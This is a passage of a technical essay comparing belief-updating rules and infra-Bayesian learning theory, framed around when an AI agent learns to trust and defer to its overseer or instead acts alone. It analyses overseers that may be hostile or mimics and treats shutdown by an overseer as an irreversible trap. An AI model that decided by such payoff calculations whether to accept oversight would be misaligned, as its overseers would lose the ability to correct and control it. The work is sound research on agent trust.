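If all five acts are good, the worst Q is one that assigned probability 1 to exactly this record and an ill-disposed overseer. Conditioning the mixture that contains it gives a probability of benevolence of 0.58, so the agent acts alone. After any record with four good acts, the lower probability is only 0.26, and the agent also acts alone. The agent therefore never carries out its plan, and gets 0.6 instead of 0.649.

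The agent goes wrong by counting the unexplained 10 per cent several times. Before the acts, the worst case can put this weight on only one record. But after seeing any record, the agent assumes that all the weight was on that one.

Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey study beliefs of this kind, which they call neo-additive, in *Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs* (2009). If δ is the initial weight on the unexplained part, then after evidence E member-by-member conditioning raises it to

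δ / ((1 − δ)π(E) + δ).

A long record is improbable under π even if every act in it is good, because so many other records could have occurred. So the weight on the unexplained part keeps growing.

| Good acts seen | Benevolence under the precise model | Weight on the unexplained part | Lower probability of benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
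| 3 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

This agent would defer after two, three or four good acts but not after five or more. Zimper (2012) shows in *The emergence of “fifty-fifty” probability judgments through Bayesian updating under ambiguity* that such agents generally fail to learn an event's true probability, even from very large amounts of independent data. If they give equal weight to the best and worst possibilities, their judgements drift towards one half, and Zimper suggests this is why people so often say "fifty-fifty".

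Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, nevertheless defends member-by-member conditioning by deriving it from axioms. One axiom, consequentialism, requires that once an event E has happened, the agent's preferences depend only on what its options yield inside E. Another requires that if the agent is indifferent, given E, between an option and a sure payoff y, then before learning whether E happens it must be indifferent between y and a plan that yields the option if E happens and y if it does not.

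In the example, deferring after five good acts is worth 0.58. A plan that defers after that record and pays 0.58 after every other one is also worth 0.58 in advance, as the axiom requires. But the axiom covers only plans whose payoff after every other record equals the value of the option chosen after this one. The agent's own plan pays other amounts after other records, so the axiom does not apply to it. Pires concedes that the rule can seem extreme, because the agent keeps distributions that gave the observed events a very small probability. She argues that it suits a conservative agent, which would reject a distribution only if it was sure the distribution was wrong.

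### Filling in the unrealized payoff

Another approach, from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), derives the later preferences from the earlier ones. To compare two options after E, the agent extends each into a full plan by assigning both the same payoff h if E had not happened, then ranks them as it would have ranked the plans before the evidence. The choice of h doesn't affect a precise Bayesian's ranking, because h adds the same amount to both plans, but it can affect a maximin agent's ranking because it can change which distribution is the worst case.

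Gilboa and Schmeidler work partly with capacities. A capacity is a single function that gives every event a degree of belief, like a probability, except that the degrees for an event and its opposite need not add up to 1. According to Wang (2003), they proved that if a capacity represents the agent's beliefs both before and after the update, h must be either the best possible payoff or the worst.

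An agent that chooses the best payoff is in effect disappointed that E happened, which Gilboa and Schmeidler consider fitting for a pessimist. They also define a maximum likelihood rule for credal sets, under which the agent keeps only the distributions that gave E the highest probability. This is the strictest form of likelihood-threshold updating. The two rules give the same result when both a capacity and a credal set can represent the agent's preferences.

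The overseer problem shows why the last condition matters. Suppose the agent's credal set contains two theories, one certain that the overseer is benevolent and one certain that it is hostile, and the agent sees one good act. Under the maximum likelihood rule, it keeps only the benevolent theory, so deferring is worth 1. If it instead assumes the best payoff outside the observed event, deferring is worth 0.5 and the agent acts alone. The two methods can disagree because no capacity exactly represents the agent's initial preferences.

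### The infra-Bayesian update, step by step

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind the cautious agent Ingrid in the betting game against Omega. Their rule works as follows, with all utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

1. The agent pairs every distribution P in its credal set with a constant, which starts at 0.
2. When evidence E arrives, the agent cuts away the part of P that lies outside E. It does not scale the rest back up to 1, so what remains is an unnormalized measure with total mass P(E).
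3. The agent adds to the constant the expected utility that P gave to the part it has cut away. This is the off-history utility.
4. The agent computes each option's expected utility under each measure, adds that measure's constant, and takes the smallest total as the option's value.
5. The agent rescales these values so that an option certain to pay 0 is worth 0 and one certain to pay 1 is worth 1.

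Let V(f, g) be the lower expectation, before the evidence, of a plan that yields f if E happens and g if it does not. The rescaled value of f is then

(V(f, g) − V(0, g)) / (V(1, g) − V(0, g)).

Rescaling doesn't change how the agent ranks its options. If the agent has only one distribution, g cancels and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule. If the denominator is 0, nothing the agent does inside E affects its worst case. The update then fails, much as Bayes' rule fails for evidence with probability 0.

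The second and third steps have to go together. Leaving the measures unscaled preserves a record of how well each theory predicted the evidence. Without the constant, though, this would make the worst predictors more influential, because all their values shrink towards 0 and the agent looks for the smallest value. The constant corrects for this by including what each theory implied the agent would receive if the evidence had been different.

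Kosoy has written that the rule is equivalent to Gilboa and Schmeidler's, and that the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism is its combination of imprecise probability with reinforcement learning. The formula has the same structure as theirs, with g in place of h, but infra-Bayesian agents can use any g, not just the best or worst payoff. The drawback is that their updated beliefs are usually no longer a plain set of probability distributions, because different measures carry different constants.

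The rule gives the right answer for the agent that was 90 per cent confident in its model. Let g be the payoff its plan would have given after every other record. Before rescaling, deferring after five good acts is then worth 0.649 and acting alone 0.593, so the agent defers, as it had planned. The plan already risked a payoff of 0 after records with four good acts, so deferring after five does not make the worst case worse.

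### Five good acts and two opposite choices

The rule can also make trust depend on payoffs that have nothing to do with the overseer. One example is the earlier agent whose credal set contains both the benevolent and the hostile theory, each held with certainty. The probability of five good acts is 0.328 under the benevolent theory and 0.010 under the hostile one. The table gives the value of each option before rescaling, under two assumptions about the payoff every other record would have brought.

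| Payoff after every other record | Theory | Deferring | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benevolent | 1.000 | 0.869 |
| 1 | Hostile | 0.990 | 0.996 |
| 1 | **Worst case** | **0.990** | **0.869** |
| 0 | Benevolent | 0.328 | 0.197 |
| 0 | Hostile | 0 | 0.006 |
| 0 | **Worst case** | **0** | **0.006** |

The agent defers if the other records would have yielded 1 and acts alone if they would have yielded 0. After rescaling, acting alone is worth 0.6 in both cases, while deferring is worth 0.97 in the first case and 0 in the second.

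Infra-Bayesian writers call the imagined adversary who picks the worst case Murphy. When the other records are worth 1, the agent loses something by seeing five good acts, because it can no longer receive that 1. This loss is much more probable under the benevolent theory. If the agent acts alone, Murphy therefore does the most harm by choosing the benevolent theory, under which the agent should have deferred. Under the hostile theory, the agent loses at most 0.010 by deferring, since five good acts would almost never occur. When the other records are worth 0, the agent is lucky to have seen five good acts, so Murphy chooses the hostile theory, under which they are so improbable.

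The payoffs could differ for ordinary reasons. Perhaps after any bad act the agent's designers would have brought in an overseer already proven reliable, worth 1 to the agent, or perhaps they would have cancelled the project, leaving it with 0. Neither arrangement gives the agent any information about its actual overseer.

If every other record would have paid some amount c, the agent defers after n good acts in a row only if

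c > 0.6 / (1 − 2⁻ⁿ).

The threshold is about 0.62 for five good acts and approaches 0.6, the value of acting alone, as the record gets longer. If c is 0.6 or less, the agent never defers.

A higher payoff on other records can also discourage trust, as it does after five good acts for the agent that is 90 per cent confident in its precise model. If that payoff is 1, deferring is worth 0.895 and acting alone 0.899, so the agent acts alone. If it is 0, deferring is worth 0.147 and acting alone 0.091, so the agent defers. Murphy controls the unexplained 10 per cent and puts it wherever the payoff is lowest. When the payoff on other records is 0, Murphy can put it all there, so the precise model alone determines the agent's decision here.

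### A defect or the price of consistency?

Two agents with the same credal set, evidence and options can therefore make opposite choices because of payoffs that neither can still obtain. Someone who accepts consequentialism will consider this a defect. The argument for the rule is that both choices are correct when judged as parts of whole plans. Before the first act, an agent that will receive 1 after every other record can guarantee itself 0.990 by planning to defer after five good acts, but only 0.869 by planning to act alone. An agent that ignored the other records would give up that difference.

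But the hostile theory is still in the agent's set. The agent defers because that theory made the situation improbable and so has little effect on the plan's value. Deferring for this reason is not evidence that the agent thinks better of its overseer. It meets the definition of trust as a higher worst-case value for deferring, but it is further from ordinary trust than anything in the earlier examples.

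The most natural choice of g is whatever the agent's own best plan would have yielded. With both theories in the set and nothing else at stake, that plan is to act alone after every record, because any plan that sometimes defers yields less than 0.6 under the hostile theory. So c is 0.6, and after five good acts deferring is worth 0.594 and acting alone 0.6. Neither the infra-Bayesian agent nor an agent that conditions member by member ever learns to trust here. Consistency does not prevent belief inertia, because it only commits the agent to the plan that was best under its prior, and that plan never defers.

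The plan also forgoes a large possible gain to avoid a small possible loss. Deferring after five good acts would raise the agent's expected utility by 0.131 if the overseer were benevolent and lower it by 0.006 if the overseer were hostile. An agent that minimised its maximum regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best it could have achieved under each theory, would accept that trade-off. By deferring after at least four good acts out of five, it would keep its regret below 0.11 under either theory, whereas always acting alone risks a regret of 0.4. Kosoy has noted that one can rewrite minimax regret as a maximin rule if hypotheses may depend on the agent's utility function, so the infra-Bayesian framework does not exclude such an agent.

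For a credal set with starting probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, planning and conditioning no longer conflict. The member at 0.1 is the worst case for every plan that sometimes defers, and remains so after any record. The agent uses that member both to plan in advance and to choose later, so it defers after four good acts under either rule.

Consistency has a more troubling effect when the overseer can issue warnings. In the dilation example, the overseer's report was true with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, the fallback was worth 0.7, and the best plan was to carry out the action whatever the report. An infra-Bayesian agent that uses this plan's payoffs as its off-history utility values the action at 0.97 after "safe" and at 0.90 after "unsafe". A precise Bayesian would reach the same values by assuming that the overseer is right nine times in ten when it says "safe" but only three times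 in ten when it says "unsafe". The agent therefore interprets each report in the way that favours its plan. It avoids the loss that dilation caused, but like an agent that follows Kyburg's rule, it carries out the action even after a warning from an overseer that is usually right.

### Rules that contradict one another

Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, compare three rules. They give the following lower probabilities for an event A after evidence E:

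- **Generalized Bayes rule** (member-by-member conditioning): the smallest value of P(A and E) / P(E) over the set.
- **Dempster's rule:** 1 − upper P(not A and E) / upper P(E).
- **Geometric rule:** lower P(A and E) / lower P(E).

For a bet on A, the infra-Bayesian formula gives Dempster's rule when g = 1 and the geometric rule when g = 0. Eichberger and colleagues call Dempster's rule pessimistic and the geometric rule optimistic. These names are misleading for the agent with one benevolent and one hostile theory, because it trusts the overseer under the pessimistic rule and distrusts the overseer under the optimistic one.

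One of Gong and Meng's examples is the three prisoners problem. A, B and C are due for execution, but one of them, chosen at random, will be spared. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard truthfully names B. If A is to be spared, B and C are both true answers, and nobody knows which one the guard would give. A's chance of survival was 1/3 before the guard spoke. After the guard's answer, the generalized Bayes rule gives a range from 0 to 1/2, Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, and the geometric rule gives exactly 0.

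By symmetry, the results are the same if the guard names C. A prisoner who uses Dempster's rule therefore knows in advance that his estimate will rise whichever name he hears, and one who uses the geometric rule knows that his will fall to 0. Either prisoner could be guaranteed to lose money by betting at these odds before and after the guard's answer, which Gong and Meng call sure loss. This is a serious objection to either rule as a general account of learning, because evidence should not support the same conclusion whatever it turns out to be.

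Gong and Meng also prove that the same evidence can have opposite effects on an opinion's precision under Dempster's rule and the geometric rule. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent confident in a model where an action is safe with probability 0.8 and the overseer's message is an irrelevant coin toss, and it allows any probabilities for the remaining 10 per cent. Its probability that the action is safe initially ranges from 0.72 to 0.82. After either message, the range widens to 0.65 to 0.84 under Dempster's rule but shrinks to exactly 0.8 under the geometric rule. The generalized Bayes rule gives the same range as Dempster's rule here.

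They also show that belief inertia occurs under the geometric rule as well as the generalized Bayes rule. An agent with no prior information cannot learn from data under either rule, however strong the data are, but it can under Dempster's rule. If the probability of benevolence could start anywhere from 0 to 1, the lower probability under Dempster's rule after n good acts is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is about 0.97 after five.

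That makes Dempster's rule attractive for an agent that knows nothing about its overseer, but the three prisoners problem shows that the rule can create confidence the evidence doesn't justify. Gong and Meng trace the disagreements between rules to information that the model leaves out, such as the guard's habits. Each rule in effect makes a different assumption about that information, so choosing a rule means making a judgement about the situation. An agent that adopts Dempster's rule because it wants to be able to trust its overseer makes that judgement without evidence.

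Eichberger and colleagues prefer the generalized Bayes rule for a different reason. In their model, an agent can be partly optimistic and partly pessimistic about what it does not understand. Under the generalized Bayes rule, this mixture stays the same after any evidence. A single observation makes the agent fully pessimistic under Dempster's rule and fully optimistic under the optimistic rule. They see no reason why learning a fact should change how optimistic an agent is. Their argument has force, but trust disappeared under the generalized Bayes rule as the good record grew longer.

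### Keeping the more confident beliefs

Some rules, such as Epstein and Schneider's likelihood threshold, fall between keeping every distribution and keeping only the best-fitting ones. Hill (2022) proposes that an agent keep the beliefs it is more confident in and give up those it is less confident in. The agent therefore needs a ranking of its beliefs by confidence as well as a credal set. Hill's rule includes member-by-member conditioning and the maximum likelihood rule as special cases, and is meant to avoid the difficulties that both have when an agent starts from complete ignorance.

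An agent might well have less confidence in any starting opinion about a particular overseer than in the claim that benevolent overseers behave well more often than hostile ones. Hill's principle then favours keeping that claim and giving up the extreme starting opinions that prevent learning. This is a more attractive reason for excluding them than the wish to learn. However, the speed of learning now depends on how the agent ranks its beliefs by confidence, and two agents with the same credal set can rank them differently.

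*Updating under Imprecise Information* (Lin 2024) also generalizes member-by-member conditioning and maximum likelihood, but treats signals as separate from the states that determine payoffs. The model can therefore distinguish an agent's attitude to uncertainty about the world from its attitude to evidence whose meaning is unclear. For example, an agent could be cautious about an overseer's character but willing to take the overseer's messages at face value, or the reverse. Lin points out that models cannot make this distinction if they treat a signal as a set of states, as the other rules in this section do.

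### What each rule does with a spotless record

The table shows how many good acts in a row it takes before the agent first defers, for three starting points: every probability of benevolence from 0 to 1, every probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and 90 per cent confidence in a precise prior of 1/2.

| Rule | Prior 0 to 1 | Prior 0.1 to 0.9 | 90 per cent confidence in 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | Never | 4 | 2, but not after 5 or more |
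| Maximum likelihood | 1 | 1 | 2, but not after 5 or more |
| Dempster's, or infra-Bayesian with 1 elsewhere | 2 | 2 | 2, but not after 5 or more |
| Geometric, or infra-Bayesian with 0 elsewhere | Never | 4 | 1 |
| Infra-Bayesian with the payoffs of its own best plan | Never | 4 | 2 |

In the last row, the agent knows from the start how many acts it will see and plans accordingly. Hill's rule has no row because its results depend on the confidence ranking. In the rule's two special cases, the results are the same as in the generalized Bayes and maximum likelihood rows.

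The maximum likelihood rule produces trust fastest when the prior is widest. An agent that starts with every probability from 0 to 1 would become certain that the overseer is benevolent after a single good act. A good act is very weak evidence, because even a hostile overseer produces one 40 per cent of the time. Likewise, a single bad act would make the agent certain that the overseer is hostile.

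The agent does not defer to a mimic under any of these rules, whichever of the three starting points it has. If a mimic is the only alternative to a benevolent overseer, the maximum likelihood rule keeps both theories. Under Dempster's rule, if the prior probability of benevolence ranges from 0 to 1, the lower probability stays at 0. For an infra-Bayesian agent with that prior, deferring is worse than acting alone, whatever fixed utility the agent would have received under the other records.

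## Guarantees and simulations for infra-Bayesian learning agents

The infra-Bayesian agents in the last section put no weights on their theories about the overseer, so they judged each action by whichever theory, benevolence or hostility, gave the worse result. In the learning theory that Kosoy and Appel built around their update rule, an agent usually has an ordinary prior over a list of hypotheses. Evidence shifts the weights on the hypotheses, but it doesn't change which choices Murphy gets to make under each one. Whether such an agent can learn to trust its overseer therefore depends on how its hypotheses describe good faith.

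### A prior over hypotheses, a worst case inside each

If hypothesis Hᵢ has weight wᵢ, the agent values a plan at

sum over i of wᵢ × (min over P in Hᵢ of E_P[u]).

The minimum is inside the sum, so Murphy chooses the worst distribution that each hypothesis permits but cannot choose the hypothesis. Kosoy has used this point to answer the complaint that infra-Bayesian agents always expect disaster. On her account, the agent assumes the worst only about things it could never learn. An agent that feared every possibility would have to plan for a stroke in the next few seconds, but an infra-Bayesian agent can learn a hypothesis that caps the probability of a stroke and plan accordingly.

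Suppose the agent in the overseer problem gives weight 0.01 to a benevolent hypothesis, under which deferring is worth at least m, and 0.99 to a hostile one, under which deferring may be worth nothing. Both hypotheses assign the usual exact probabilities to good acts, so the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The off-history utility does not affect the choice because it adds the same amount to every option. Deferring is therefore worth m times the weight on benevolence, compared with 0.6 for acting alone.

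| Good acts seen | Weight on benevolence | Value if deferring pays 1 | Value if it pays at least 0.7 | Value if it pays at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

If benevolence means a payoff of 1, the agent defers after eight good acts, like the earlier agent whose lowest starting probability was 0.01. If benevolence guarantees only 0.7, it defers after ten. With a guarantee of 0.5, it never defers, even when it is practically certain that the overseer is benevolent. The agent can learn a guaranteed minimum payoff, and it trusts the overseer only if that minimum is higher than the payoff from acting alone. The margin can be small, since with a guarantee of 0.61 the agent defers after thirteen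 good acts.

The prior also affects whether a mimic can get the agent to defer. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.01 to a benevolent overseer with a payoff of 1, 0.005 to a mimic and 0.985 to an openly hostile overseer. Good acts gradually rule out the hostile overseer but leave the other two weights in a ratio of two to one, so the value of deferring approaches 0.67. The agent defers after ten good acts, although it has learned nothing about whether the overseer is benevolent or a mimic. If the mimic's weight were more than two thirds of the benevolent overseer's, the agent would never defer. It would also never defer if a single hypothesis covered both the mimic and the benevolent overseer, because Murphy would then choose which of them the agent faced.

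So what counts as "unknowable" depends partly on the agent's list. Epstein and Schneider's agent made a similar choice when it decided at the start which features of the urns it could learn about. The weights also need a justification. A precise prior prevents belief inertia in the same way that excluding the most suspicious priors did, but somebody still has to choose the 0.01. Infra-Bayesian theorists often suggest a prior that favours simple hypotheses, but benevolence may not be simpler to describe than mimicry.

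### Regret against a guaranteed minimum

Learning theorists often avoid choosing a prior by requiring an agent to do well under every hypothesis on its list. They measure its performance by regret, which is how far it falls short of some standard. For an ordinary learner, the standard can be how well the best policy for the true environment does. An infra-Bayesian learner is compared with an easier standard, the most it could have guaranteed if it had known which hypothesis was true but not what Murphy would do.

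Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines this for bandits, which are problems where an agent repeatedly chooses among the same options and sees an outcome each time. Let V(H) be the highest lower expectation that any option has under hypothesis H. After N rounds,

regret = N × V(H) − (lowest expected total reward that Murphy can cause within H).

Murphy may change the distribution from round to round and react to everything the agent has done. A list of hypotheses is learnable if some way of acting makes the average regret per round approach 0 under every hypothesis as the agent's horizon grows. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses a slightly stricter definition, under which total regret over T rounds must grow no faster than Tᵖ for some p below 1.

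In a repeated version of the overseer problem, the agent chooses in each round between deferring and acting alone for a payoff of 0.6. It has two hypotheses. Under the first, deferring has an expected payoff of at least 0.7, while the second sets no minimum. Regret is therefore measured against a payoff of 0.7 a round under the first hypothesis and 0.6 under the second. An agent that always acts alone has a regret of 0.1 a round under the first hypothesis, however many rounds it plays, so an agent with low regret has to try deferring.

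Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a short proof that every list of bandit hypotheses of this kind is learnable when there are finitely many options. The agent chooses the option with the best average result so far and occasionally tries the others, less and less often but without ever stopping. If deferring guarantees 0.7, the average result of deferring will eventually be close to 0.7 or higher, so the agent will not settle on an option that averages less.

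Murphy sees the agent's whole policy and can behave well for a while to teach it the wrong lesson. Suppose deferring to the overseer gives a reward of 0.9 in each of the first 500 rounds and nothing after that. The average reward for deferring takes another 250 rounds to fall to 0.6, the reward for acting alone, so the agent keeps deferring through 250 betrayals. Yet its total reward over the 750 rounds is 450, the same as if it had acted alone throughout. The regret guarantee therefore holds, but because it applies to total reward, it permits long runs of misplaced trust as long as no single betrayal loses much more than a good act gains.

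An overseer that is better than its guarantee poses no problem for such an agent because, as Appel and Kosoy observe, several hypotheses can be true at once. For example, an overseer that always gives a reward of at least 0.9 also satisfies a guarantee of 0.7. An agent with low regret under every hypothesis will get at least about as much reward as the highest true guarantee on its list, so a finer list lets it benefit more from a good overseer.

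### How fast the agent can learn, and at what cost

With only a few options, existing algorithms for adversarial bandits already handle this kind of regret. Kosoy therefore studies problems with infinitely many options, such as setting the timing of a city's traffic lights. Her results need four assumptions:

- Each hypothesis constrains only the average outcome of an option.
- The constraints are linear equations rather than inequalities.
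- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too abruptly as the outcome changes.
- A list of finitely many numerical parameters describes every hypothesis, and the constraints depend on these parameters linearly.

Under these assumptions, her algorithm's expected regret over N rounds is at most of the order

R × S⁻¹ × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N + D_Z² × C,

ignoring logarithmic factors. D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, D_W is the number of equations in each, and C is the range of the reward. R and S measure how awkward the geometry is. S, for instance, is small when the constraints only just touch the set of possible outcomes. Because the regret grows with √N, the average regret per round shrinks towards 0.

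One of her examples is a patient with three symptoms. The doctor learns how treatment affects the chances of two of them and assumes the worst about the third, which follows no known pattern. Here S is 1, R is at most 12, D_Z is 10 and D_W is 5. If the hidden constants were 1 and the reward ranged from 0 to 1, the leading term would fall below the trivial limit of N only after about 21 million monthly treatments, so the bound would give no nontrivial guarantee within a patient's lifetime. The bound covers the worst case, and real performance could be far better.

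The assumption about equations matters for an overseer because "deferring gives an average reward of at least 0.7" is an inequality. Kosoy reports that simple hypotheses that only set such a minimum on the reward often had poor regret bounds. This isn't a problem when the agent has just two options, but it could be if the agent had to choose among infinitely many kinds of request, each with its own minimum. The framework can still represent some hypotheses of this sort if the agent observes more than its reward.

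Her algorithm keeps every hypothesis that the evidence has not ruled out, picks the one with the highest guaranteed value, and acts on it. The agent is pessimistic about what each hypothesis leaves open but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. In the repeated overseer problem, an agent built on this principle would defer from the first round, before the overseer had any record, and stop only when the results refuted the guarantee of 0.7. If deferring in fact yielded 1 in 40 per cent of rounds and 0 in the others, a standard statistical test at the 1 per cent level would reject the guarantee after about 26 rounds. By then the agent would have lost about 5 compared with acting alone.

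Appel and Kosoy improve the bound and extend the theory beyond simple bandits. Their algorithm chooses actions that either have low regret or help to distinguish the hypotheses. The central quantity is the greatest regret the agent must risk among hypotheses that its actions would barely distinguish from its current beliefs. A list of hypotheses is learnable if this quantity shrinks fast enough as the agent's tests become sharper, and if the agent can estimate well enough. If the quantity shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can learn the list. In the linear problem, the regret bound now grows with D_Z instead of its square, and with √D_W instead of D_W^(5/6). By the same rough estimate, these changes would reduce the 21 million treatments to about 72,000.

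They also cover problems with several stages, where an action affects the situation the agent faces next. With T episodes of H steps each, S possible situations and A actions, they obtain regret of order H√(S³AT), again ignoring logarithmic factors. One intended application is a robot that works among people. The robot can learn fixed probabilities for how objects move, but it has only a set of distributions for what people do, and people may react to its earlier behaviour in ways it cannot predict. An agent with an overseer is in a similar position, although the people in the example do not supervise the robot.

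None of these bounds shows that an agent could do the necessary computations in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, find one case where it can. The options and the outcomes each fill a ball in ordinary space, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that relate an option to its average outcome. The set of outcomes that satisfy these equations must also not be tangent, or nearly tangent, to the outcome ball. Their algorithm then runs in polynomial time, meaning no more than a fixed power of the problem's size, and its regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on √T in general, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case. They also show that several small generalizations are NP-hard, so solving them efficiently would give efficient solutions to a large class of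 problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

A simpler version of their algorithm, with regret of the order T^(2/3), shows how little the agent has to know. The agent repeats one option for a whole block of rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the set of outcomes it considers possible, it enlarges that set. Murphy may never use some of the freedom that the true hypothesis allows, in which case the agent never finds out about that freedom. The agent therefore need not distinguish an overseer who must act well from one who always does, because low regret requires only that it respond to what the overseer actually does.

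### Why traps block the guarantees

The betrayals in the earlier example were harmless on balance because the agent could stop deferring and recover. A trap is an action whose bad consequences the agent cannot undo. Matolcsi gives the standard example of two environments in which the first move sends the agent permanently to Heaven or to Hell, and the move that leads to Heaven in one leads to Hell in the other. No policy has low regret in both, so a list of environments that contains both is not learnable.

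Suppose deferring once gives the overseer permanent control. A benevolent overseer then gives a reward of 1 in every later round and a hostile one gives 0, while acting alone still gives 0.6. If the agent has no evidence about which overseer it faces and defers at the start with probability p, its regret per round is 0.4(1 − p) with the benevolent overseer and 0.6p with the hostile one. Its worst-case regret is lowest at p = 0.4, where both are 0.24, and a longer lifetime does not reduce it.

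Observation can help if it comes before the irreversible step. If the hostile overseer behaves well less often than the benevolent one, the agent can act alone while it watches and then decide with little chance of error, which makes the list learnable again. If a mimic replaces the hostile overseer, watching gives no information and the regret of 0.24 a round remains. An agent with a prior would still have a best choice here, but no guarantee that it would turn out well under both hypotheses.

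The theorems assume there are no traps. A bandit problem offers the same options every round, and in the staged problems each episode starts afresh. Matolcsi also describes a result of Kosoy's for environments with finitely many hidden states, which requires that the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does. An overseer that can permanently shut the agent down violates this condition. Matolcsi considers traps a large open problem for both ordinary and infra-Bayesian learning theory, since the real world is full of them, the most notable being death.

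### What low regret leaves open

Even without traps, low regret does not ensure sensible behaviour. Kosoy gives an example in a comment on Matolcsi's essay. In each round, the agent sees either a good signal, which adds no loss, or a bad one, which adds a loss of 1. It also chooses between an action that adds no loss and one that adds a loss of 0.1. Its only hypothesis allows any signals. The first action is plainly better, but an agent that takes the second after every good signal also has no regret, because Murphy can only inflict the loss of 0.1 by showing a good signal and forgoing the loss of 1 from a bad one. In the worst case the good signal never appears, so the guarantee doesn't usefully constrain what the agent does when it does appear.

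The same gap exists when the overseer is better than any of the agent's hypotheses can explain. If the highest guarantee on the agent's list is 0.7 and the overseer actually delivers 0.95, the agent can waste up to 0.25 a round and still meet its regret bound. Matolcsi gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns. If the rain stops and the agent finds a coin, which is more good luck than any of its hypotheses can explain, the regret bound does not prevent it from touching the stove.

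Kosoy replied that the agent would touch the stove only to explore, and that a natural learning algorithm would do so only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile. Matolcsi answered that the agent in his story had already finished exploring. Kosoy then looked for a stronger requirement that would exclude this behaviour. She suggested requiring convergence to a policy that stays optimal when a little noise is added to the hypothesis, but withdrew the proposal because two hypotheses can both be true even when no policy is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may never be entitled to stop exploring.

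Choosing the best policy for a given prior removes some of these failures but not all. Matolcsi imagines observations that spell out a message in Morse code, promising a long-lasting reward if the agent spends a while taking an action that lowers its reward. When the promised reward fails to arrive, a new message apologises and promises a larger one. An agent whose prior strongly links such messages to kept promises can go on complying for a substantial part of its life. He finds that this can happen to both Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents. The prior has to be contrived, but an overseer that keeps renewing its promises is a more plausible source of such messages than a natural process like the weather.

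One suggested remedy is a hypothesis that limits how bad unexplained events are on average. Matolcsi doubts that it works, because an average needs a time frame. If the average covers a fixed period, such as ten rounds, ever longer runs of bad and good outcomes would eventually refute the hypothesis. If it covers the agent's whole life, the agent could not test the hypothesis without spending much of that life on it. The hypothesis "this overseer does well on average" has the same problem. An agent that allowed a lifetime average of 0.7 could accept years of bad conduct because it expected better conduct later.

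Matolcsi calls the general guarantees that theorists can currently prove "pretty weak", though he still considers them an advance on the ordinary theory. In his best example, the true environment produces a bad signal at every position not divisible by a square number above 1, about 61 per cent of positions, and a good signal elsewhere. No finite-state model describes this sequence exactly. A simple infra-Bayesian hypothesis can require a good signal at every multiple of four or nine and leave the remaining two thirds of positions to Murphy. This accounts for most of the good signals, so an agent with low regret under that hypothesis cannot have a seriously harmful habit that this sequence would trigger. By analogy, an agent needs only a guarantee that accounts for most of a benevolent overseer's good conduct, not a complete model of the overseer. Nobody has shown how rich a list of such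 guarantees an agent would need outside these examples. Matolcsi's essay predates the bounds for staged problems, but those bounds also compare the agent only with what its hypotheses guarantee.

### A simulated infra-Bayesian agent

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues presented what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It stores a finite set of weighted measures with their constants, updates them by the infra-Bayesian rule, and chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. As a check, they gave it a single measure in four ordinary two-option bandits, and it made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses.

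In a second task, one option paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other paid 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process chose new probabilities in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always took the second option, which guaranteed an expected payoff of at least 0.4 per round. It would keep doing so even if the first option kept paying more, which the researchers regard as correct because an adversary could be making that option look attractive. The Bayesian agents did worse in the worst case, but the researchers had given them priors concentrated on single corners of the permitted range. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have made the same choice as the infra-Bayesian agent.

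The most informative task is the trap bandit. One option pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent must learn which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying option also carries a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which option pays more but assigns no probabilities to whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents have precise priors over both. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy for the true world, a stricter standard than Kosoy's. The table covers agents that always choose the option they currently value most.

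| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99 per cent | Bayesian, prior of 0.99 on risky | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99 per cent | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 on risky | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1 per cent | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1 per cent | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 on risky | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

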